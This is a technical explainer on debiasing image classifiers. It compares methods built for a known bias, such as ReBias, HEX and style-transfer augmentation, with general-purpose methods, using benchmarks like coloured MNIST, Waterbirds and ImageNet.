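# Debiasing methods built for a known bias compared with general-purpose debiasing

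## What it means to know the form of a bias

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its average error on a set of labelled examples is low, but it doesn't specify which features of the picture the network should use. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a network can do well in training by classifying the ground, and it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Debiasing methods try to prevent this. Some target one kind of misleading feature that their designers know in advance, while others are meant to work for any misleading feature.

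A *bias attribute* is a feature, like the grass, that goes along with the label in the training data but does not define the class. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls the features that do define the class, such as a bird's wings, *intrinsic*. The *form* of a bias is the kind of attribute involved, such as a colour, a texture, a background or a person's gender. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a bias attribute a *shortcut* only when a trained model relies on it. The survey also points out that the data do not determine which features are intrinsic. The lake behind a duck is incidental to someone sorting birds by their bodies, but someone sorting the same pictures by habitat needs the lake and not the duck.

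### Coloured digits

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, built a data set in which the experimenter controls all of this. They assigned a colour to each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and coloured the background of every training image. With probability ρ an image gets its own digit's colour, and otherwise it gets one of the other nine. At ρ = 0.1 colour carries no information about the digit, and at ρ = 1 it identifies the digit exactly. Bahng and colleagues call the data set Biased MNIST, but colour-biased MNIST is a safer name because a quite different data set is also called Biased MNIST.

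Take ρ = 0.99 and imagine a classifier that uses colour and ignores shape. On test images painted by the same rule it scores 99%. On test images with colours assigned at random it is right one time in ten, so it scores 10%. (Bahng and colleagues trained a network of roughly this kind and report 100% and 10%; for a pure colour-reader the arithmetic gives 99% for the first.)

An example is *bias-aligned* if its bias attribute agrees with its label in the usual way, and *bias-conflicting* otherwise. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines an example as bias-aligned if a classifier following the unintended rule would get it right. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) still uses both terms. The *conflicting share* is the percentage of training examples that are bias-conflicting, here 1%. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 600 are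 bias-conflicting, spread over 90 wrong pairings of digit and colour. That leaves six or seven images per pairing to show that, for example, a three can appear on the seven's colour.

*Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set, or under a weighting, in which the bias attribute does not predict the label. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) gives one way to compute it, which is to split the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and bias attribute, measure accuracy in each group and take the unweighted average. Coloured digits have 100 such groups. The colour-only classifier scores 100% in ten of them and 0% in the other ninety, so its unbiased accuracy is again 10%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, which is 0% for this classifier.

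These measures can give very different results in a real experiment. In tests by Bahng and colleagues at ρ = 0.99, a debiasing method called LearnedMixin reached 88.3% unbiased accuracy but only 33.6% accuracy on images with the usual colours. Unbiased accuracy is an average over 100 groups, and only ten of them have the usual colours, so poor accuracy on those ten lowers it just slightly.

The damage is less severe but still large on images closer to ordinary photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographed birds onto water or land, usually the background expected for that bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training minimises average loss and does no debiasing; papers call it empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training.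 A network trained this way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group.

Such figures are hard to compare across papers for two reasons. First, a model that relies only on the shortcut scores 10% on a balanced test with ten classes but 50% with two, which can be mistaken for partial success. For this reason, Lee and colleagues tested models only on bias-conflicting images for one of their datasets, which has faces labelled young or old and gender as the bias attribute. Second, the share of conflicting images doesn't determine the difficulty by itself. With 1% conflicting images, standard training reached 89.1% unbiased accuracy on colour-biased MNIST, but Nam and colleagues, who coloured the digits differently and used a simpler network, got 50.3%.

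### Three levels of prior knowledge

Suppose someone wants a classifier that identifies the coloured digits by shape. The methods they can use depend on what they already know about the bias.

The most one can know is the value of the bias attribute for every training example: this image is green, that one is red. Such an annotation is a *bias label*, and a method that needs bias labels in training is *label-based*. The standard example is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks. Standard training lowers the average loss over all examples. Group DRO computes the average loss within each group g and lowers the largest of them:

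$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and ℓ for its loss on an image x with label y. A low average loss can then no longer hide a high loss on the few waterbirds on land. But a network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so training has almost nothing left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the bias attribute, Group DRO at first scored 41.1% in the worst group, the same as standard training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, it scored 88.3%.

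Coloured-digit datasets come with bias labels because the experimenter assigned the colours. For other datasets, someone has to understand the bias well enough to annotate the training set. Tsirigotis and colleagues note that annotators may have biases of their own, and that privacy can rule out labelling attributes such as ethnicity. Texture is even harder to label, because nobody has a list of all textures. Automatic labelling works better for some biases than for others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested a tool called SpRAy, which groups images by the regions a model relied on. Its labels were most accurate when the bias attribute was background brightness, but the study could not derive reliable labels for gender in CelebA.

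A person may know only the form of a bias, for example that the background colour predicts the digit, without having annotations for any image. A *tailored* method builds this knowledge into its design. ReBias, the method of Bahng and colleagues, trains a network to differ from a second network that is limited to small image patches and can therefore pick up colour and texture but little shape. Knowing the form in this sense means being able to name a restricted model that could learn the bias and little else. For video, the restricted model might use single frames, and for questions about pictures, it might receive the question without the picture.

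To know the form of a bias, someone must first diagnose it. Nam and colleagues consider this more laborious than labelling. In their example, researchers had to synthesise restyled images before they could establish that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rely on texture. That is a fair description of the first discovery, but researchers need to diagnose a bias only once for each kind of data, whereas they must label every example. Anyone who trains on ordinary photographs today can use the texture finding without repeating the original work.

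General-purpose methods are meant for the lowest level of knowledge, where one knows neither the values nor the form of the bias. Learning from Failure, for instance, treats whatever a network learns first as the bias. Training such a method takes no annotation, but someone still has to choose settings and decide when to stop, and ordinary validation images favour the biased model because they are mostly bias-aligned. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method that trains without group labels but is tuned on a small labelled validation set. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) finds this common among methods advertised as label-free, so "no knowledge of the bias" often means only that none is used during training. Tsirigotis and colleagues cite evidence that many of these methods perform much worse without validation labels.

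The literature sorts methods in much the same way. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) divides debiasing into supervised, bias-tailored and unsupervised methods. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by whether they need bias labels and whether they need the bias type in advance. The only combination missing from its comparison is a method that needs the labels but not the type, presumably because nobody can label a bias without knowing what it is.

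### Three questions about effectiveness

Papers tend to report that a method "works" or "generalises" without distinguishing whether it works on the bias it was built for, on a different bias, or when several biases are present at once.

HEX shows how easily the first two questions can be confused. It is an older tailored method that measures texture from the grey levels of neighbouring pixels and removes that information from the network's features. On colour-biased MNIST at ρ = 0.99, it scored 24.7% unbiased accuracy, against 89.1% for standard training. Bahng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, since HEX defines bias as texture and the bias here was colour. But HEX also did worse than standard training on a bias that Nam and colleagues class as texture. They ran it on small photographs of objects in which each class usually came with one kind of image corruption. With 5% conflicting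 images, it scored 21.7%, against 45.2% for standard training. If HEX fails even on the form of bias it was built for, its failure on colour is weak evidence about transfer. However, the corruptions may not really match that form. They include frost, which is arguably a texture, and in a similar set also changes of brightness, which hardly are. The first question therefore depends on how finely one divides biases into forms.

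The third question matters because collected data rarely have a single bias. *The Clever Hans Mirage* cites MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays in which hospital tags, strips and medical devices may all correlate with the diagnosis. A second bias also makes examples that conflict with every bias much rarer. If the coloured digits also had a small symbol in the corner that independently matched the digit 99% of the time, only 1% of 1% of the images would conflict with both colour and symbol, or about six in the whole training set. A network that learned to ignore colour could still rely on the symbol, and a test that varied only colour would not reveal this.

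### The usual criticism, and what a general method assumes

Lee and colleagues (2021) make the two standard objections to tailored methods, that someone must recognise the bias before the method can start and that a method designed for one form of bias leaves other forms alone. *BiasEdit* (2026) still uses the first objection to motivate work on unknown biases. That objection is about the effort required, and it is strong where nobody has looked at the data closely. The second is an empirical claim that only tests on other biases can settle, since a method designed for colour might also help against another bias.

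A general-purpose method isn't given the form of the bias, but it still has to assume something. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) says that with an unknown bias "an assumption of bias is required", and Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this in *ZIN*. Their example has a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no features, the first matching the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. In one possible world, the first feature is the cause and matches 75% of the time throughout the data, while the second is a bias that matches 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. In a second possible world, the second feature is the cause and matches 85% of the time throughout, while the first is a bias that varies between 70% and 80%. When the halves are combined, both worlds produce the same data, so no method that uses only inputs and labels can tell which feature is the cause. Lin and colleagues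 extend the result well beyond this example.

Another experiment used two sets of red and green digits. In the first, shape was the intended feature and colour was the bias, and in the second the roles were swapped. In the test data, the bias attribute matched the label only 10% of the time. Because noise was deliberately added to the labels, even a perfect model could reach only about 75% accuracy on the first set and 85% on the second.

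| Method | Told which half each image came from? | Shape intended | Colour intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses a biased model's mistakes to guess how the data is divided, then looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every part. IRM does only the second step, because it is given the true division. IRM did well on both sets, while each of the three methods that weren't given the true division did well on one and badly on the other.

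General-purpose methods may still work, because the proof covers only what the data alone can determine. Networks learn some features more readily than others, and may well pick up a flat colour sooner than the shape of a digit. A method that treats the easy feature as the bias assumes that, in the data people care about, the easy feature is usually the wrong one. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is still prior knowledge, vaguer than "the bias is colour", and the training set cannot confirm it.

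Many of these methods also assume that the training data contain at least a few bias-conflicting examples of every kind. Giving more weight to rare examples, for instance, doesn't help when there are none. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested existing methods on photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task was to identify the object's shape. When they left some combinations of shape and colour out of the training data, most of the methods they tried failed to improve on standard training.

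## Networks limited to small patches, used against colour and texture bias

A training set cannot show which of its features is the bias, so someone has to specify it. In ReBias, Bahng and colleagues do this by adding a second network whose architecture limits it to small patches, and they penalise the main network when its outputs depend on those of the second. HEX uses a measure of texture instead of the second network. Both methods date from 2019–2020, and later methods have scored higher.

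### Choosing a network that can learn only the bias

A convolutional network passes a picture through layers of small filters called kernels. The *receptive field* of a unit is the part of the picture that can affect its output, and it grows with the size of the kernels and the number of layers. For the coloured digits, the main network has four layers of 7×7 kernels, so its last units can respond to most of a digit. The restricted network has the same layers but with 1×1 kernels, so each unit depends on a single pixel. A final step averages over all positions, so the output depends on which colours occur and how often, but not on where.

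For photographs, the main network is ResNet18, a standard image classifier with a receptive field of 435 pixels. The restricted network, BagNet18, replaces many of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels and has a receptive field of 43 pixels, enough for a patch of fur or water but rarely for a whole animal. For video, the main network has kernels that extend over time and cover 19 frames, while the restricted network processes one frame at a time, so it can detect a swimming pool but not the motion of a swimming stroke.

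Bahng and colleagues state two conditions that a class G of restricted networks should meet. Write X for the input, B for the bias attribute and S for the *signal*, meaning the features that should determine the answer:

$$\text{Recall:}\quad \text{for every } p(B,X) \text{ there is a } g\in G \text{ with } p(B\mid X)\approx g(X)$$

$$\text{Precision:}\quad \text{every } g\in G \text{ satisfies } g(X)\perp S \mid B$$

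The recall condition requires that some network in the class can detect the bias, however it appears in the data. The precision condition requires that the network's output carries no information about the signal beyond what the bias attribute already provides. For example, among digits on a green background, the output must not differ between threes and sevens.

Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Even a 1×1 network can in principle measure how much ink a digit contains, and an eight usually has more than a one. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and added weaker biases. With 15% conflicting images, the 1×1 network reached 15.5% unbiased accuracy, compared with 10% for a network that uses only colour, so it had probably learned something about the digits too. Bahng and colleagues expect this, so they add the comparison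 with G as a penalty instead of barring the main network from using anything G can detect.

### The objective

Let f be the main network, g a restricted network from G, and 𝓛 the ordinary classification loss. ReBias solves

$$\min_f \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_g \big( \mathrm{HSIC}(f,g) - \lambda_g\, \mathcal{L}(g) \big) \Big\}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the outputs of the two networks depend on each other. Training alternates between two updates on each batch of images. One changes f to lower its classification loss and its dependence on g. The other changes g to lower its own classification loss, which pushes it towards the bias, and to raise its dependence on f. As a result, f cannot keep the penalty low just by differing from one particular biased network. If f still uses colour in some way, g can learn to use it in the same way,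 and the penalty rises again. Both weights, λ and λ_g, are 1 in all the experiments.

Ordinary covariance would be a poor measure here because it only detects linear relations. If U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and V is U², then U determines V completely, but their covariance is zero. HSIC avoids this by comparing similarities. Take a batch of m images and compute, for each pair, how similar the outputs of f are, using a function that is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Do the same for g. This gives two m×m tables. After subtracting the mean of each row, multiply the tables entry by entry and add up:

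$$\mathrm{HSIC}_0(f,g)=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde f_{ij}\,\tilde g_{ij}$$

The sum is large if the pairs that are similar under f are also similar under g. (Training uses a corrected version of this estimate, without its statistical bias.) The underlying quantity is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(U,V)=\lVert C_{UV}\rVert^2_{\mathrm{HS}}$$

where C is a generalised covariance between non-linear functions of U and of V, and the norm measures its total size. With the similarity function used here, it is zero exactly when U and V are independent.

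On coloured digits, the 1×1 network gives the same output for a green three and a green seven, so the penalty pushes their representations in f apart. It gives different outputs for a green three and a red three, so the penalty pulls their representations in f together. Both changes help f classify digits by shape. Bahng and colleagues prove that, for linear networks with normally distributed inputs, independence amounts to the two networks using orthogonal directions in the data. They have no such theorem for the non-linear networks used in practice.

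An accurate classifier can't bring the independence penalty to zero, though. At ρ = 0.99, nearly every three in the training data has the colour assigned to threes, so a perfect shape classifier predicts "three" almost only for images of that colour. Its predictions on the training data are therefore strongly correlated with colour, even though it ignores colour. Some fairness research uses independence within each class instead, but ReBias penalises dependence overall. Its objective is therefore a compromise between accuracy and independence, and theory alone doesn't settle whether that compromise produces a classifier that relies on shape.

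A small experiment by Bahng and colleagues suggests that knowing which feature to avoid can take the place of missing bias-conflicting examples. They made two-dimensional points in three classes, with one coordinate as the signal and the other as the bias, and describe the training data as perfectly biased. A small network reached 55% accuracy on unbiased test data with standard training, and 89% with ReBias and a restricted network that received only the bias coordinate.

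### Coloured digits

Bahng and colleagues trained each method three times at each of four strengths of bias (ρ), with between 60 and 600 conflicting images in the training set. The first four columns of figures below give unbiased accuracy at each ρ, and the fifth gives their average. The last column gives average accuracy on test images coloured by the training rule.

| Method | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.990 | Average | Same colours as training |
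| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 10.4% | 33.4% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 51.2% | 100% |
| HEX | 10.8% | 16.6% | 19.7% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 74.1% |
| LearnedMixin | 12.1% | 50.2% | 78.2% | 88.3% | 57.2% | 15.2% |
| RUBi | 13.7% | 43.0% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 60.2% | 99.7% |
| ReBias | 22.7% | 64.2% | 76.0% | 88.1% | 62.7% | 100% |

ReBias has the best average, but most of its lead over standard training comes from the ρ = 0.997 column, where it is 31 points ahead. It is only 4 points ahead at 0.995 and one point behind at 0.990. The baseline at 0.997 is also unstable, since standard training's 33.4% has a standard error of 12.1 points. In the rerun, Chakraborty and Das got 48.6% for standard training at this setting and 62.0% for ReBias, which reduces the gain to 13 points.

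Chakraborty and Das also tested weaker biases. When 2% to 15% of the images conflicted with the bias, standard training beat ReBias every time, but by at most 0.3 points. At 2%, both already scored above 93%. Colour bias in these digits therefore needs correcting only when colour predicts the label almost perfectly, and ReBias does help in those cases. They suspect that the data set is too easy, since a flat background colour is about the simplest bias one could add.

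RUBi and LearnedMixin also use a restricted network, but they work on the class scores and have no independence penalty. RUBi reweights the main network's scores so that examples the restricted network can answer count for less in training. LearnedMixin trains the restricted network, freezes it, and then combines its scores with the main network's. If an image has its usual colour, the combined answer is already right, so the main network learns little from it. This probably explains why LearnedMixin, which drops the restricted network at test time, does so badly on images with their usual colours.

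The ranking of RUBi and LearnedMixin is less certain than the table suggests. Both come from work on language, and Bahng and colleagues adapted them to images. Chakraborty and Das report that the published code for LearnedMixin does not use the ensemble that defines the method. Their rerun of RUBi gave 65.8% at ρ = 0.995 and 84.4% at ρ = 0.990, compared with 90.4% and 93.6% in the paper by Bahng and colleagues. They claim in their summary that their results agree within 1%, but few of these figures are that close. RUBi beats ReBias for the two weaker biases in the original results, but ReBias is better for all four in the rerun.

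### Photographs and videos

ImageNet has no texture labels, so Bahng and colleagues used image clusters as a substitute in their test. They took images from nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and grouped them into nine clusters by low-level features that capture edges and colours. They then computed accuracy for each combination of class and cluster and averaged over the combinations with more than ten images. This gives rare combinations, like a crab on grass, as much weight as common ones.

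By this measure, ReBias raised unbiased accuracy from 88.8% to 90.5%, but the standard error of the second figure is 1.7 points, as large as the gain. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 90.8% to 91.9%, so the network may have improved overall without becoming less dependent on texture. One of the paper's own analyses suggests this is what happened. On the four of the nine classes that have a dominant texture cluster, accuracy rose from 90.6% with standard training to 94.8% with ReBias. On the other five, it rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, so the gap between the two groups did not shrink.

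The stronger evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, often because of the background. ReBias raised accuracy on it from 24.9% to 29.6%, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.6, while RUBi reached 27.7% and LearnedMixin 15.0%. Small gains in this area are generally suspect, however. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) ran significance tests on other methods against texture bias and found that they did not reliably beat standard training. The choice of optimiser, the routine that updates the network's parameters, also matters about as much as ReBias does. Replacing Adam with AdamP raised the unbiased accuracy of ReBias on the nine classes from 92.6% to 94.5% in a separate set of runs.

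Chakraborty and Das's rerun failed on this data set. They had a smaller graphics card and reduced the batch from 128 images to 16, and training with ReBias broke down after the first pass through the data. HSIC compares every image in a batch with every other, so 16 images give a noisy estimate. Adding up the updates from eight small batches still leaves out the comparisons between images in different batches. Bahng and colleagues confirmed to them that the method needs large batches. The failure reflects this practical limit and doesn't refute the original result, but that result has no independent confirmation on this data set.

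For video, the training data were ten classes from Kinetics, a large collection of clips of human actions in which the setting often reveals the action. The test data came from Mimetics, in which mime artists perform the same actions without the usual objects or places. Standard training scored 54.5% on Kinetics and 18.9% on Mimetics, the latter barely above the single-frame network's 18.4%. ReBias scored 55.8% and 22.4%, but guessing would give about 10%, and the network still loses more than half its accuracy without the usual context. Mimetics also has only 713 videos in 50 classes, so ten classes come to perhaps 140, and the 3.5-point gain would be about five videos.

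RUBi and LearnedMixin did worse than standard training on Mimetics, scoring 13.4% and 11.4%. They also scored only 22.4% and 12.3% on Kinetics, where the bias helps. Bahng and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that did not converge, so these results are a poor test of how well either method handles bias.

### A texture measure applied to colour

HEX comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*. It starts from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a way of describing texture that goes back to the 1970s. For an image A, the entry in row k and column l counts how often a pixel of grey level k has a neighbour of grey level l in a chosen direction:

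$$G_{k,l}=\sum_{i,j} I(A_{i,j}=k)\; I(A_{i+1,j}=l)$$

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A smooth surface fills the diagonal of the matrix, because neighbours have the same level, while fine black-and-white stripes fill the cells that pair dark with light. The matrix keeps no record of where in the picture a pair occurred, so it loses most of the shape. HEX reduces the image to 16 grey levels and uses a version of the matrix with adjustable parameters, so that it can train along with the network.

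Wang and colleagues checked whether this measure captures texture and little else. They mixed four collections of digits and gave the measured features to a simple classifier. It identified the collection an image came from 74% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the digit 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. With features from a small ordinary network, it identified the collection 69% of the time and the digit 45% of the time.

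The removal step is linear regression. For a batch of images, let F_A be the table of class scores computed from the main features and the texture features together, with one row per image and one column per class. Let F_G be the same table computed from texture alone. HEX trains on

$$F_L=\big(I-F_G(F_G^{\top}F_G)^{-1}F_G^{\top}\big)F_A$$

where I now stands for the identity matrix. This is what remains of each column of F_A after the best linear prediction from F_G has been subtracted. Scores that texture could have predicted vanish, so the network can lower its loss only by finding something else. At test time, it uses the main features alone.

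HEX did reasonably well on the biases it was designed for. In one experiment, a network classified the expressions of cartoon faces in greyscale images whose backgrounds were correlated with the expression. Most methods got worse as this correlation grew, while HEX stayed fairly stable. On PACS, which tests whether a classifier trained on some styles of picture works on another, such as sketches or cartoons, HEX averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

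HEX's 18.0% average on the coloured digits thus comes from a direct test of a texture method on another form of bias. Bahng and colleagues point only to the mismatch between texture and colour, but the formula suggests why HEX fails to remove the colour bias. Grey levels record brightness and discard hue, so a bright red and a darker green can have the same grey level. A flat background adds to the diagonal cell for its brightness, and the projection may remove that brightness information. But the hue stays in the main features and still identifies the digit almost perfectly.

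This explains why HEX fails to help, but not why it did far worse than standard training, which averaged 51.2%. A method that merely overlooked colour should score about the same as standard training. HEX even lost a quarter of its accuracy on images with the usual colours, where hue alone would have been enough. Part of the damage may come from the edges of the strokes, which create pairs of neighbouring pixels with different brightness. The matrix therefore contains some information about the digit, and the projection removes it. Wang and colleagues saw this on ordinary MNIST but describe the loss as slight. They also report that HEX's accuracy can fluctuate dramatically during training. Chakraborty and Das could not investigate further because the code for this comparison was not public. The safest reading is that a texture measure gives no protection against colour, and that this implementation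 had another problem that has little to do with transfer.

### What carries over to another bias

ReBias used the same objective against colour, texture and static cues in video, changing only the restricted network. Bahng and colleagues also propose, but don't test, a network that ignores word order for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method transfers well in that sense, but someone who knew the new bias had to design each new network. The experiments never pair a restricted network with the wrong bias, so they don't show what happens when a user guesses the bias incorrectly.

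If the restricted network cannot detect the bias, recall fails and the penalty has no useful target. Chakraborty and Das make this point about biases in shape or in the presence of a background object, where a small receptive field gives no particular advantage. A failure of precision, where the restricted network also detects the signal, could be worse. In CelebA, with gender as the bias, a network limited to small patches would be good at detecting the label, hair colour, so ReBias would push the main network away from the feature it is meant to use. It is hard to think of a restriction that would let a network recognise gender in a face but not the colour of the hair. Colour, texture and static cues suit this method because the bias is visible in a smaller piece of the input than the signal.

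### What later work did with the idea

By 2023, methods that use less prior knowledge of the bias had outperformed ReBias on its own data set. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione, 2023) compares methods at all three levels of prior knowledge. The paper's own method uses neither bias labels nor a specified form of bias. It trains a standard network, finds the point in training when the misclassified images lie farthest from their correct class, and uses the network's predictions at that point as estimated bias labels. BCon+BBal, by contrast, receives the true colours.

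| Method | Knowledge of the bias | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | None | 11.2% | 40.5% | 72.4% | 88.4% |
| Learning from Failure | None | 15.3% | 63.7% | 90.3% | 95.1% |
| Nahon and colleagues | None | 58.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| ReBias | Form | 26.5% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| BCon+BBal | Labels | 94.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.1% |

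Labels help most when conflicting images are rarest. Knowing the form of the bias, at least as ReBias uses it, helps less than a good general method at every strength of bias. The 58.7% result varies by 21.8 points between runs, so that lead is uncertain. A flat, easily learned colour also suits methods that use an ordinary network's mistakes to find the bias.

Later work has kept using the restricted networks more than the independence penalty. In *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) object that ReBias and HEX require extra models, which take time and computing power. Yet their own method needs bias attributes that are known or estimated by a bias-capturing model. In Nahon and colleagues' comparison on nine-class ImageNet, several newer methods, including Learning from Failure, use BagNet18 to find the images that conflict with texture.

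Nahon and colleagues tested their method with two networks for identifying the bias, BagNet18, which is suited to texture bias, and an ordinary ResNet18. The difference in scores shows how much it helps this method to know that the bias is texture. On nine-class ImageNet, the method scored 96.4% with BagNet18 and 95.5% with ResNet18. On ImageNet-A, the scores were 34.5% and 34.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

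Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) also use a single-frame network in StillMix, a method for video presented in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*. They train the network to guess the action from a still frame and collect the frames on which it is most confident, such as a golf course for golf. When training the video model, they blend these frames into videos of any action and keep each video's label. The static content then no longer predicts the label, while the movement stays intact.

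Li and colleagues compared StillMix with FAME, which cuts out the moving foreground and replaces the background. FAME targets scenery and leaves the actor's clothes and equipment in place. They first tested both methods on videos with the original actors in front of striped patterns, then pasted in a motionless figure from a video of another action. Adding the figure lowered FAME's accuracy by about five points and StillMix's by about two. No one had specified clothing or equipment as a possible source of bias for StillMix. A network that works on one frame at a time can learn from anything visible in that frame, so the designer had to know only that the source of the bias did not move.

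## Restyled training images, used against texture bias

ReBias and HEX leave the training images as they are and change how the network learns from them. Someone who knows that the bias is texture can instead change the images so that texture no longer predicts the label. All of these methods assume that networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture. Much later work made the same assumption, but since 2025 several groups have disagreed about whether it is true and, if it isn't, what remedies for texture bias achieve.

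### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how networks classify images whose shape and texture point to different classes. They combined a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin using *style transfer*, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The result has the cat's outline and the elephant's grey, wrinkled skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the cat photograph as a tabby cat with 71% confidence and the combined picture as an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

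The full *cue-conflict test* uses 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and clock. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, and kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out of the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

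$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

If a network assigns 100 images to their shape category, 300 to their texture category and the other 800 to something else, its shape bias is 25% (100/400).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. People told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

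Restyled pictures are used mainly because they stay closer to photographs than black silhouettes or line drawings, which are simpler ways to remove texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on both silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing because the whole picture is unfamiliar, rather than because the texture is missing.

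### Training on paintings

ImageNet may not require a network to learn shape. A network limited to patches of 9×9 pixels has the correct class among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time (top-5 accuracy). Geirhos and colleagues therefore built Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet picture the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434.

The procedure, called AdaIN, starts with an already trained network that converts the photograph and the painting into feature maps. Each map records how strongly one visual pattern occurs at each position. AdaIN then rescales every map c of the photograph so that it has the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map s of the painting:

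$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s)$$

A second network turns the rescaled maps back into a picture. Each pattern is still strongest where it was strongest in the photograph, so most of the object's layout survives, but the pattern's average strength and contrast now come from the painting. The new picture keeps the photograph's label. A lemur may come out in thick brushstrokes or in ink, and because the paintings are chosen at random, the style doesn't help predict the label.

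When trained and tested on the restyled pictures, the 9×9 network reached 10.0% accuracy and an unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, so restyling removes most of the useful texture. Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues had made the test images with a different style-transfer algorithm, so familiarity with AdaIN's artefacts can't explain the rise.

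The gains in ordinary performance depend on how the two kinds of picture are mixed. The table gives three measures: accuracy on ImageNet, a score for locating objects in photographs (higher is better), and an error score averaged over 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog (lower is better).

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
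| Ordinary images | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Restyled images | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on restyled images alone lowers accuracy by 16 points and does not improve overall robustness to corruptions. It helps with noise, but makes the network worse on most kinds of blur, changes of brightness and JPEG compression. Joint training on restyled and ordinary images gives the best robustness and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A further round of training on ordinary images raises accuracy slightly above its original level, but loses more than half of the gain in robustness. The paper's title includes the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness", which is true of the network given this further round but not of the one trained only on restyled images.

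### Shape, or just more variety?

Restyling makes texture useless as a guide to the label, but it also shows the network far more varied pictures. Training on varied pictures often helps by itself, so a gain in robustness might have nothing to do with shape. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated the two effects with edge maps, which are black-and-white tracings of the contours in a photograph. Edge maps keep shape and remove almost all texture without adding variety of style.

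They trained ResNet18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes. One network was trained only on photographs, and each of the others was trained first on one kind of altered picture and then on altered pictures and photographs together. The table below shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

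| Added training images | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
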